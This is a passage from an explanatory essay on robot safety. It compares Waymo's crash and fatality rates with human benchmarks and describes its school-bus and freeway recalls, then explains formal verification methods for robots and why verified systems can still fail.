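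This left 64 crashes for Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The two studies agree closely on injuries, although their benchmarks are very different. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Much of the gap probably comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes and the extra weight it gives to busy neighbourhoods. The choice of benchmark can greatly change the size of the improvement, but Waymo does much better than either benchmark.

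Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% higher than the human rate in the preprint and 4% higher in IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But Waymo had only just started driving there and had two crashes in just over half a million miles. With so few crashes, its true rate could have been anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

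Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities where Waymo starts operating later. They also say that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a driverless service "safe".

### Deaths in the record

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to prove they are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to meeting that requirement only if they include no deaths.

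Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo to January 2025. Understanding AI mentions another that September, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The collision threw the motorcyclist into the path of another car. (A man also died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), but that was after June and outside the five areas.)

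Waymo doesn't publish a count of fatal crashes, but its total of about three serious crashes includes them. The record therefore probably contains two or three fatal crashes, unless Waymo is still waiting for police reports on others. With two deaths, the cars would need 578 million miles to meet Kalra and Paddock's standard, and with three they would need 711 million. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles are consistent with a true rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate.

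This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count can include fatal crashes that someone else caused, while the human figure counts each death once, however many vehicles the crash involved. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. In the areas they studied, human drivers were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, or about six times over Waymo's distance. If six is the true average, a count of two or fewer would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15%.

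The evidence therefore leans in Waymo's favour but doesn't reach the usual 5% standard. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The insurance institute's study found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

### School buses and closed lanes

While Waymo was building up this record, its cars repeatedly broke the basic US rule that drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. The rule exists because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, media reports of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus led the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

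Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had finished updating them by 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

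In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

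The timing doesn't prove that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and Waymo's cars have driven many more miles since. To settle the question, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, and what share they passed.

Some later incidents may also have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

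Freeway construction zones have caused similar trouble. Waymo issued a recall after the 13 incidents of April and May 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the cars could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

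The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then imposed its freeway ban, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

Waymo filed its two November recalls on the 19th. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, says the company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a fix. The recall over hand-directed traffic followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

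### How a low crash rate can hide a gap

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people face, because otherwise their crash rate would not be so much lower than people's. This is a good argument for common situations. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet drivers who run red lights and pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars. If they handled these badly, their crash rate would be higher.

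The argument is much weaker for situations that are rare or where mistakes seldom cause a crash. A situation's contribution to the crash rate is the product of how often the car meets it, how often the car then makes a mistake, and how often that mistake leads to a crash. A car can be incompetent at handling a situation and still have a low crash rate if the first or last factor is small.

Suppose the cars meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally pass one bus in 20, and hit a child in one of every 10,000 illegal passes. Over 271.3 million miles, they would pass about 1,360 buses illegally, but the expected number of injured children would be only 0.14. Nobody could detect an effect that small among roughly 180 injury crashes. The number is low partly because a child who sees a car coming will usually wait.

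The crash rate also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so even a perfect record there would be no evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes. If Waymo moved much of its driving onto freeways, a fault that had barely mattered could become one of its main risks.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. A passenger may be much safer in a Waymo than in an ordinary taxi, while a road worker behind a line of cones may be in more danger from the Waymo. California's regulator acted on the danger to road workers. Rivers quotes its finding that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", which it based on the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones.

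## What does a formal proof about a robot establish?

A formal proof about a robot covers rare situations as fully as common ones, as long as the model used in the proof includes them. A crash record gives little evidence about rare situations because it contains so few of them. When a robot's behaviour fits in a table, a computer can produce the proof by checking every row, but a proof about a robot that moves freely among people requires algebra.

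### Checking every state

Model checking works on robots that engineers can describe as a set of states, with rules for moving between them. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works on a tiny landing, three squares long, with a wall at one end and stairs at the other. It has cliff sensors and a bumper at the front but no sensors at the back. It follows the first of these rules that applies:

- If the cliff sensors detect an edge ahead, turn round.
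- If the bumper touches something, reverse one square and turn round.
- Otherwise, drive forward one square.

The household also has a cat, which may get in the robot's way at any moment. The table lists every state and every transition, meaning a move from one state to the next.

| State | Position | Facing | Next state if the cat is elsewhere | Next state if the cat is in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
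| 1 (start) | Beside the wall | Stairs | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | Middle | Stairs | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Beside the stairs | Stairs | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Beside the stairs | Wall | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | Middle | Wall | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | Beside the wall | Wall | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | Fallen downstairs | – | 7 | 7 |

(In state 1 the robot can't reverse through the wall, so it only turns round.)

Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "at some moment from now on" and ○ means "at the next moment". With ¬ for "not", the requirement that the robot never falls is

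□ ¬(state 7)

The model checker searches outwards from state 1. After one move the robot can be in state 2 or state 6. A second move can also take it to state 3, and a third to state 4. The fourth move can take it to state 5 or state 7, and state 7 violates the requirement. The checker stops and returns the path as a counterexample:

1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 7

The robot drives to the stairs, turns round, finds the cat in its way and reverses over the edge. If the cat stays elsewhere, the robot repeats states 2 to 6 forever, so someone could watch it for a month without seeing the fault.

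One repair is to make the robot wait if something blocks it just after it has turned at an edge. In the table, the last entry for state 4 changes from 7 to 4. The checker searches again and reaches states 1 to 6, and none of those rows now leads to state 7. Every future move starts from one of those rows, so the robot never falls.

The checker can also test a liveness property, such as the robot always getting back to its charging dock beside the wall:

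□ ◇(state 1 or state 6)

This is false. The counterexample is a loop in which the cat sits down in front of the robot in state 4 and never moves. Assuming that the cat always moves eventually isn't enough, because the cat could block the robot each time it reaches the middle and send it round 5 → 3 → 4 → 5. The requirement holds if the cat eventually leaves for good.

### One robot, two answers

Real robots have far more than seven states. Each extra yes-or-no sensor can double the number of states, so 30 sensors can produce more than a billion combinations. Engineers call this the state explosion problem, and they deal with it partly by leaving details out of the model.

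Details left out of a formal model can change the result of verification, as happened with the home assistant robot Care-O-bot. *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014) proved that if a person told the robot to go to the kitchen, it would eventually get there. *The fridge door is open* (Dixon, Webster and colleagues) later found that a corresponding requirement was false in a new model of the same robot.

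Both results are correct. In the earlier model, the doorbell never rang and only the person could set off a behaviour, so nothing competed with the trip to the kitchen. The later model let sensor readings change at any moment and included the robot's priorities and interruptions, so a ringing doorbell could stop the robot from reaching the kitchen. The later model also had about a fifth as many states, partly because the researchers wrote it directly for the model checker and left out short delays. They tracked a one-hour delay in 15-minute steps.

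Dixon and colleagues checked seven requirements and found four false, each for a reason they had predicted. They also found one small bug in the robot's rules, a wrongly set flag, but according to Dixon they found it by reading the rules rather than by running the checker. Building a model forces people to read a robot's rules very closely, which may be useful even when the proof only confirms what they expected.

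### Proof for continuous motion

A real robot moves continuously, and a person can approach it from any distance at any speed, so no program can list every possibility. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used algebra to cover all the possibilities at once for wheeled robots that drive forward along curves.

Their model is a hybrid system, which combines separate decisions with continuous motion. It repeats this control cycle any number of times:

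1. Each obstacle takes any direction and any speed up to a maximum, V.
2. The robot brakes fully, or stays where it is if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve. It may accelerate only if every obstacle is far enough away to pass a distance test.
3. Everything moves for at most ε seconds, and then the cycle starts again.

Differential equations describe the motion in the third step. The two main ones are p′ = vd, which means the robot's position p changes at speed v in direction d, and v′ = a, which means its speed changes at rate a.

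The model doesn't specify how the robot chooses among the options that pass the test. The proof therefore covers any control software that keeps to those options, whether it picks the fastest route or picks at random.

To show that the robot is safe after any number of cycles, the researchers needed an invariant. This is a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every cycle and rules out a collision. Let D be the distance to an obstacle and b the rate at which the robot brakes. The invariant is that whenever the robot is moving,

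D > v²/2b + Vv/b

The first term is the robot's braking distance. Braking takes v/b seconds, so the second term is how far the obstacle could travel in that time.

The robot starts at rest, so the invariant holds initially. While the robot brakes, the right-hand side shrinks at the rate v + V. The gap D can't close faster than that, even if the robot and the obstacle head straight for each other, so D stays larger than the right-hand side. If the robot accelerates, the distance test must ensure that the invariant will still hold when the next cycle begins. Because the right-hand side is never negative, D is always above zero while the robot moves, so the robot touches nothing.

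This reasoning works for a straight line, which is the worst case because a robot on a curve never gets further from its starting point than the length of the path it has driven. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that the robot stays safe even if obstacles change direction between its decisions.

The researchers checked the proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem-proving program that accepts a conclusion only if each step follows by its rules of logic. It completed 85% of the steps automatically, but they had to supply the invariants. AI may take over some of this work. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to produce proofs for KeYmaera's successor, KeYmaera X. If a language model suggests a bad invariant, the prover should reject it, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem.

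### Who can still get hit

A proof that a robot is safe requires a definition of "safe." No robot can prevent every collision, because someone can run into it while it stands in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define a safe robot as one that avoids collisions that would be its fault, and they prove four versions of this property.

| Kind of safety | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about others | Who can still get hit |
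|---|---|---|---|
| Static | It never touches a stationary obstacle. | Nothing else moves. | Anyone who moves |
| Passive | It never touches anything while it is moving. | Nobody exceeds a known top speed. | Someone who runs into the robot after it stops, even if it stopped right in front of them |
| Passive friendly | It also stops far enough away for others to stop. | They also react within a known time and brake at a known rate. | Someone who doesn't look or doesn't try to stop |
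| Passive orientation | While moving, it never touches anything that was in view when it chose its path, and it stays within the area it could see. | Nobody in view exceeds a known top speed, and everyone out of view keeps clear. | Someone who comes from behind or from the side, even while the robot is moving |

A robot vacuum cleaner with static safety will never bump into a sleeping cat, but the guarantee lapses when the cat gets up.

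Passive safety is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The researchers note that it allows a robot to "go kamikaze" by stopping where others can't avoid it. The Waymo that blocked a freeway lane just past an entrance ramp was passively safe once it had stopped, even though a car trying to get round it hit a pickup truck.

Passive orientation safety suits roads with marked lanes, where drivers can tell which way a vehicle is facing and are responsible for not hitting it from behind. It suits a nursery less well, because a toddler who runs up behind a robot doesn't know that they are responsible for avoiding a collision.

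### The distance in metres

For passive safety, the test that the robot must pass before it accelerates is

D > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

where A is the robot's greatest acceleration. The first two terms are the invariant. The last covers the robot's reaction time. For up to ε seconds the robot may be speeding up while the person keeps walking, and afterwards it needs longer to stop because it is going faster.

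Suppose a hospital delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second and people walk towards it at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, brake at 2 metres per second squared, and make a new decision every 0.1 seconds. The table also shows the result if the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared.

| Part of the distance | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
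|---|---|---|
| Robot's braking distance | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |
| Person's approach while the robot brakes | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |
| Reaction time | 0.38 m | 0.51 m |
| Total | 1.38 m | 2.51 m |

Most of the 1.38 metres is needed because people move. If everything around the robot stood still, 0.41 metres would be enough. Passive friendly safety needs more room because the robot has to leave others space to stop. If people take up to 0.7 seconds to react and then slow down at 2.5 metres per second squared, that adds 1.5 metres, for a total of 2.88 metres.

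Suppose the software assumes the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, but on a freshly mopped floor the robot manages only 1. A nurse is 1.4 metres away and walking towards the robot. That distance passes the test, so the robot accelerates for a tenth of a second and then brakes. If it could brake as assumed, it would stop with just under 2 centimetres to spare. On the wet floor, it reaches the nurse about half a second after it starts to brake, still moving at 0.6 metres per second.

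The theorem is still true, but it applies only to robots that brake as well as their software assumes, and this robot does not brake that well on the wet floor.

Large safety distances can also slow a robot down or keep it from passing through a doorway. In one of Mitsch and colleagues' examples, a robot going through a doorway with 25 centimetres of clearance is allowed to move at 0.61 metres per second if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 if obstacles can move at 1 metre per second. In another example, a faster robot is not allowed through at all when obstacles can move at 2 metres per second.

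These speeds are so low partly because the test uses one top speed for every obstacle, so it assumes that even a door frame could move toward the robot at that speed. The researchers then proved a version in which each obstacle has its own top speed. They also relaxed the test in other ways, for example by letting the robot accelerate gently when full acceleration would be unsafe. Each change needed a new proof but gave the robot more freedom without weakening the guarantee.

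### Errors in sensing and braking

Mitsch and colleagues also proved that the robot stays passively safe despite three kinds of error, as long as each error has a known limit:

- **Position.** If the robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the delivery robot adds 10 centimetres to the distance, which becomes 1.48 metres.
- **Speed.** The robot assumes that it is going as fast as its measurement allows. An error of up to 0.1 metres per second raises the distance to about 1.5 metres. The proof still assumes that the robot can tell when it has stopped.
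- **Acceleration and braking.** The floor may weaken both by up to a known factor. In the worst case the robot accelerates fully on a dry patch and then has to brake on a wet one. If the wet patch can halve its braking, the distance is 2.51 metres, as in the right-hand column of the table.

If an engineer had allowed for a wet floor, the robot would therefore have stayed clear of the nurse, but it would also have had to stay almost twice as far from everyone on dry floors.

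The researchers proved each of these three results assuming the other two errors were absent. A real robot has all three errors at once, so a proof about it would have to cover them together.

The limits also have to be absolute. Many sensors occasionally exceed their stated error. An engineer can still put the stated error into the formula, but Mitsch and colleagues point out that the result is then a probability of safety instead of a guarantee.

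### Proving that the robot gets somewhere

A robot that never moves satisfies all four kinds of safety, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness properties.

The simplest concerns a robot driving along a straight, empty lane to a target area. The robot has to approach slowly enough to stop inside the area. With an approach speed u and a target area of length L, the condition is

uε + u²/2b < L

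If the delivery robot approaches at 0.5 metres per second, the area has to be more than 11 centimetres long. The theorem then establishes that the robot can reach the area and that it never overshoots.

"Can reach" means only that at least one possible run gets to the target area. The robot could still stay where it is. The researchers therefore also proved a version with a deadline, in which every run ends with the robot stopped in the target area on time. For a delivery robot starting from rest 10 metres away, the theorem covers any deadline longer than about 21 seconds. To prove this, they could no longer allow the robot to brake at arbitrary times.

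Other traffic makes liveness much harder to prove, because someone determined to block a robot can always step into its new path. For a robot crossing a junction, the researchers assumed that the other vehicle always keeps moving at some minimum speed, so it can't park in the middle. This is similar to assuming that the cat eventually leaves the landing. They didn't prove that a robot can get through a crowd, so a delivery robot could satisfy the passive safety theorem and still be stuck in a corridor throughout visiting hours.

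Later projects apply the same logic to more realistic software. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) extends a proof to the machine code that checks a robot's decisions while the robot is running. The guarantee holds only if the robot moves as the physical model assumes and another program supplies collision-free plans.

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the part of the Autoware driving system that steers a car along a planned path. A detailed model of it was too difficult to verify, so Ishii proved safety and liveness for a simpler model, then measured how closely simulated runs of the real software matched that model. The software came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target points.

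"Safety" here means staying close to the planned path. The theorem would still hold if that path went through a pedestrian, so it doesn't conflict with the simulated tests in which Autoware often hit people who crossed away from marked crossings.

### Reachable sets and barriers

Engineers have two other common ways to prove that a continuously moving robot stays out of trouble.

**Reachability analysis** calculates where the robot could end up. An engineer specifies a set of starting states, and software works out every state the model could reach from them within a certain time. The exact set, R, is usually too complicated to calculate, so the software finds a simpler and larger set, S, that contains it. If U is the set of unsafe states, the proof succeeds when

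R ⊆ S and S ∩ U = ∅

In words, S includes everything reachable and nothing unsafe.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner starts to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared when it is 5 to 6 centimetres from the stairs and moving at 0.2 to 0.3 metres per second. It needs between 1.3 and 3 centimetres to stop, so it stays between 2 and 6 centimetres from the edge, and the proof succeeds. If the range of positions computed by the software had included the edge, the engineer wouldn't know whether the robot could fall or whether the software had overestimated the range. The software can also have bugs, and *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) is about checking such results by proof.

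**A barrier certificate** avoids calculating where the robot goes. It is a function B that gives each state a number, with three properties:

- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the robot moves.

A robot that starts at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise on the way. For a braking delivery robot, the invariant supplies such a function:

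B = v²/2b + Vv/b − D

B starts below zero if the robot begins to brake in time, and it would be above zero if the robot touched someone while moving. It never increases, because D can't shrink faster than the first two terms do. Checking these properties is fairly easy once someone has found B, but finding it can be very hard. Failing to find a suitable B doesn't show that the robot is unsafe.

### Which methods engineers use

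Azaiez and colleagues counted how often each method appeared in the 181 papers in their survey, which covered 2007 to 2024.

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification (checking each run as it happens) | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Plan synthesis (generating a plan from the specification) | 17 |
| Control synthesis (generating a controller from the specification) | 15 |
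| Specification alone | 6 |

Some papers appear in more than one row, and 31 combined different methods. 117 papers described the robot as states and transitions, as in the landing example, and only 12 used differential equations. Most of this work is therefore probably about what a robot decides to do rather than how it physically moves. For requirements, 90 papers used temporal logic and another 21 used a version with probabilities. That version suits requirements such as one Dixon mentions, that a factory robot should complete at least 95% of its handovers.

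The survey may exaggerate the lead of model checking. Its search terms named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, and Azaiez and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured those three over other methods. They also didn't search SpringerLink directly, although Springer publishes many conference papers on formal methods. But model checking was also the most common method in an earlier survey, and its popularity makes sense because the checker runs automatically once someone has built the model, and a counterexample is easy to show to a colleague who doesn't read logic.

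### The theorem in full

Mitsch and colleagues write all their safety theorems in the same form:

φ → [model] ψ

If the condition φ is true at the start, then ψ is true after every possible run of the model. For the delivery robot, a full statement of the passive safety theorem is:

> Suppose the robot starts at rest and nothing around it moves faster than 1.5 metres per second. Suppose it accelerates at no more than 1 metre per second squared, brakes at 2, and makes a new decision at least every 0.1 seconds. Suppose its measurements are correct, its software makes only the choices the model allows, and everything moves as the equations describe. Then the robot never touches anything while moving.

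This proof contains no failure rate or confidence level, and a million successful deliveries would not make it more certain. It shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but someone still has to check the assumptions on the ward. Safety proofs about other robots, whichever method produced them, likewise show that a requirement is never violated if certain assumptions hold.

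## How can a formally verified robot still fail?

A hospital could buy a delivery robot with a computer-checked proof that it never touches anything while moving, and the robot could still injure a patient. Investigators would have four places to look for the cause:

- The specification may leave out a hazard or state it wrongly. For example, the robot may stop right in front of a running nurse, which the requirement allows.
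- The model may misdescribe the world. The floor may be wetter than the proof assumes.
- The code or hardware may differ from the model. A programmer may have entered the braking rate in the wrong units.
- The proof tool may be faulty and accept a proof that doesn't work.

Researchers have documented all four in verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in more than eight months of searching three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers so that a service can survive if one crashes. Two of the bugs were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and 11 were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk.

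### Gaps in the specification

Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and computers resend a message if they get no reply, so users expect a system like IronFleet to carry out each request only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. A robot with the same gap in its specification could carry out a single command to move forward one metre twice, and so travel two metres.

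IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include handling duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. But even the researchers, who were looking for problems, didn't notice the omission at first, so an ordinary user could easily have missed it.

Chapar had a simpler mistake in a sample program for sharing photos. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty, which could never fail because the program had just confirmed that the post said "Uploaded".

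### Errors in the model

Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could prevent a server's users from ever seeing the update it carried, and sometimes later updates too.

Robots need models of people as well as of networks. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. According to a blog post, *Safety and formal proofs in robotics*, which summarises the official investigation, the car's software was built on the assumption that pedestrians cross only where they are allowed to. It also kept reclassifying the object it detected, and each time it discarded the object's recorded path and started predicting again. The system was not formally verified, but a proof that relied on the same assumption would not have covered this pedestrian.

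### Differences in the code and hardware

Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data to disk. The code for this was outside the proof, and it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one. If the computer crashed in between, the data was lost.

Even code covered by a proof can fail when it runs. One function that Verdi generated from verified code crashed a server by using more memory than the computer had set aside for it. This happened when another server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover memory use.

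Almost all robot software also passes through a compiler, which translates what programmers write into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on random programs. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. That included CompCert, which has a proof that its translations are correct. The proof didn't cover the part of CompCert that first reads the program, where the researchers found six bugs. One of them made a compiled program evaluate −1 as greater than 1.

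CompCert's description of one type of processor also left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. This could count as an error in the model or as a difference between the model and the hardware. The mistake did little harm, because the next program in the chain rejected the faulty instructions.

### Faults in the proof tool

IronFleet's developers used a program called NuBuild to send each file to the verifier and read the result. If the underlying theorem prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual summary, which listed no errors, and then a second message reporting the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary and treated the file as verified. While the prover kept crashing, any program would pass, even one that asserted something false. Simply running out of memory could crash the prover, and developers saw no warning.

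### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the rules that keep the copies of the data consistent. Such protocols are hard to get right, and the researchers found many protocol bugs in the records of mature unverified systems. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting layer. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result for CompCert is similar. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing it and did not find the kind of bugs in its optimising stages that they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, they could no longer make its latest development version produce wrong code.

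In these systems, the proofs worked well where they applied, and most of the problems came from the few hundred lines of code that connected the verified parts to everything else. A robot depends on much more outside its verified code, including its sensors, its wheels, the floor and the people in the corridor.

### Can a proof apply to a physical machine?

On 5 October 1960, a US early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was visiting New York.

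In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that proving the system's software correct wouldn't have prevented the false alarm. Mathematicians can prove that a program fits a model of the world, but they have no comparable theory of whether the model fits the world. The station's designers hadn't thought of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of a formal model too.

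Smith also thought "correctness" was the wrong word for what such proofs establish. He suggested "relative consistency", meaning that a program agrees with a specification. His example is a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, but the specification's author wanted 2 and 7. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, the program could return −1 and −14.

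The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that completely reliable verification of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm by deduction alone because it is an abstract, logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and people can learn how physical systems behave only from experience.

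In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, saying that verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that at least one eminent researcher, Tony Hoare, had. Hoare had indeed written that, in principle, pure deduction from a program's text could reveal all the consequences of running it.

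Other replies engaged with Fetzer's argument. Barwise describes one by Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 review of the dispute. They argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical description that the difference hardly matters. They saw verification as a science that aims to make very accurate predictions about computers, and said that if Fetzer's argument ruled out such a science, it would also rule out physics.

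Barwise, a logician, largely agreed that program verification is applied mathematics and has the same uncertainty as other applied mathematics. Engineers who calculate the load on a bridge also rely on a model that they can't prove is right. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people built the machines and understand them. But he warned against confusing a model with the thing it describes, which he thought both verification researchers and mathematicians were prone to do.

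A more useful distinction for robots comes from *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a 1989 draft by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy imagined a program that gives landing instructions at an airport. One kind of specification concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, such as a rule that it clears a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program obeys this rule is a purely mathematical question. Another kind requires that the planes land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of planes that aren't using the system. Proving that the planes will land safely therefore requires a theory of how all these behave.

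Ladkin (2019) offers a much shorter refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Any real program running on real hardware meets a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that nobody can prove anything about a physical program, but a hospital would learn nothing from a proof that its robot will either hit someone or not.

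Fetzer's main point was that no proof by itself guarantees how a physical machine will behave. That point still holds after these replies, mostly because his critics accepted it. Proofs can still be useful, and Fetzer denied having said otherwise. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against him, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", according to a blog post by egdaylight. This is close to what Smith had said, but it doesn't contradict the letter, which objected to how Fetzer had described the field's aims.

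The remaining disagreement is about how well models fit the world, which depends on the machine. Bevier and his colleagues had a good case for logic gates, because manufacturers make them to match a mathematical description. A model of a hospital robot's surroundings has to describe nurses and floors, which aren't made to match one. Smith's concern about the model is therefore more serious for a robot than for a compiler.

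Smith's criticism that specifications tend to be as complicated as programs, and just as prone to mistakes, is weaker for some specifications. For example, "never touch anything while moving" is far shorter than the software that has to satisfy it, so people can think much harder about each word.

### Can people tell whether a specification is right?

Researchers often assume that people can read a formal specification and see what it permits. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers claiming that people can understand specifications in temporal logic. None of these papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

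Siu and colleagues then tested it on 62 people, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red team, whose players never moved. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, or STL, which adds time limits to the usual symbols, so that a formula can require a robot to reach a place within 20 seconds. For each specification, participants chose one of three answers:

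- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that meet it let blue lose.

This can be harder than it looks. Here is an invented example in ordinary temporal logic:

□ ¬(touching red) ∧ ◇(holding the flag) ∧ ◇(at home)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the formula requires blue never to touch a red player, to hold the flag at some moment and to be at home at some moment. But if blue starts at home, it meets the last requirement before moving. It can then pick up the flag, stand still forever and satisfy the whole formula without winning.

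Each participant judged 30 specifications and earned money for correct answers. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and the format changed from one question to the next. They preferred the English but did not do significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the main problem. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, though their scores varied widely. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

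Participants also approved specifications too readily. They were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who trusts a robot vacuum after seeing it stop once at the stairs makes a similar mistake.

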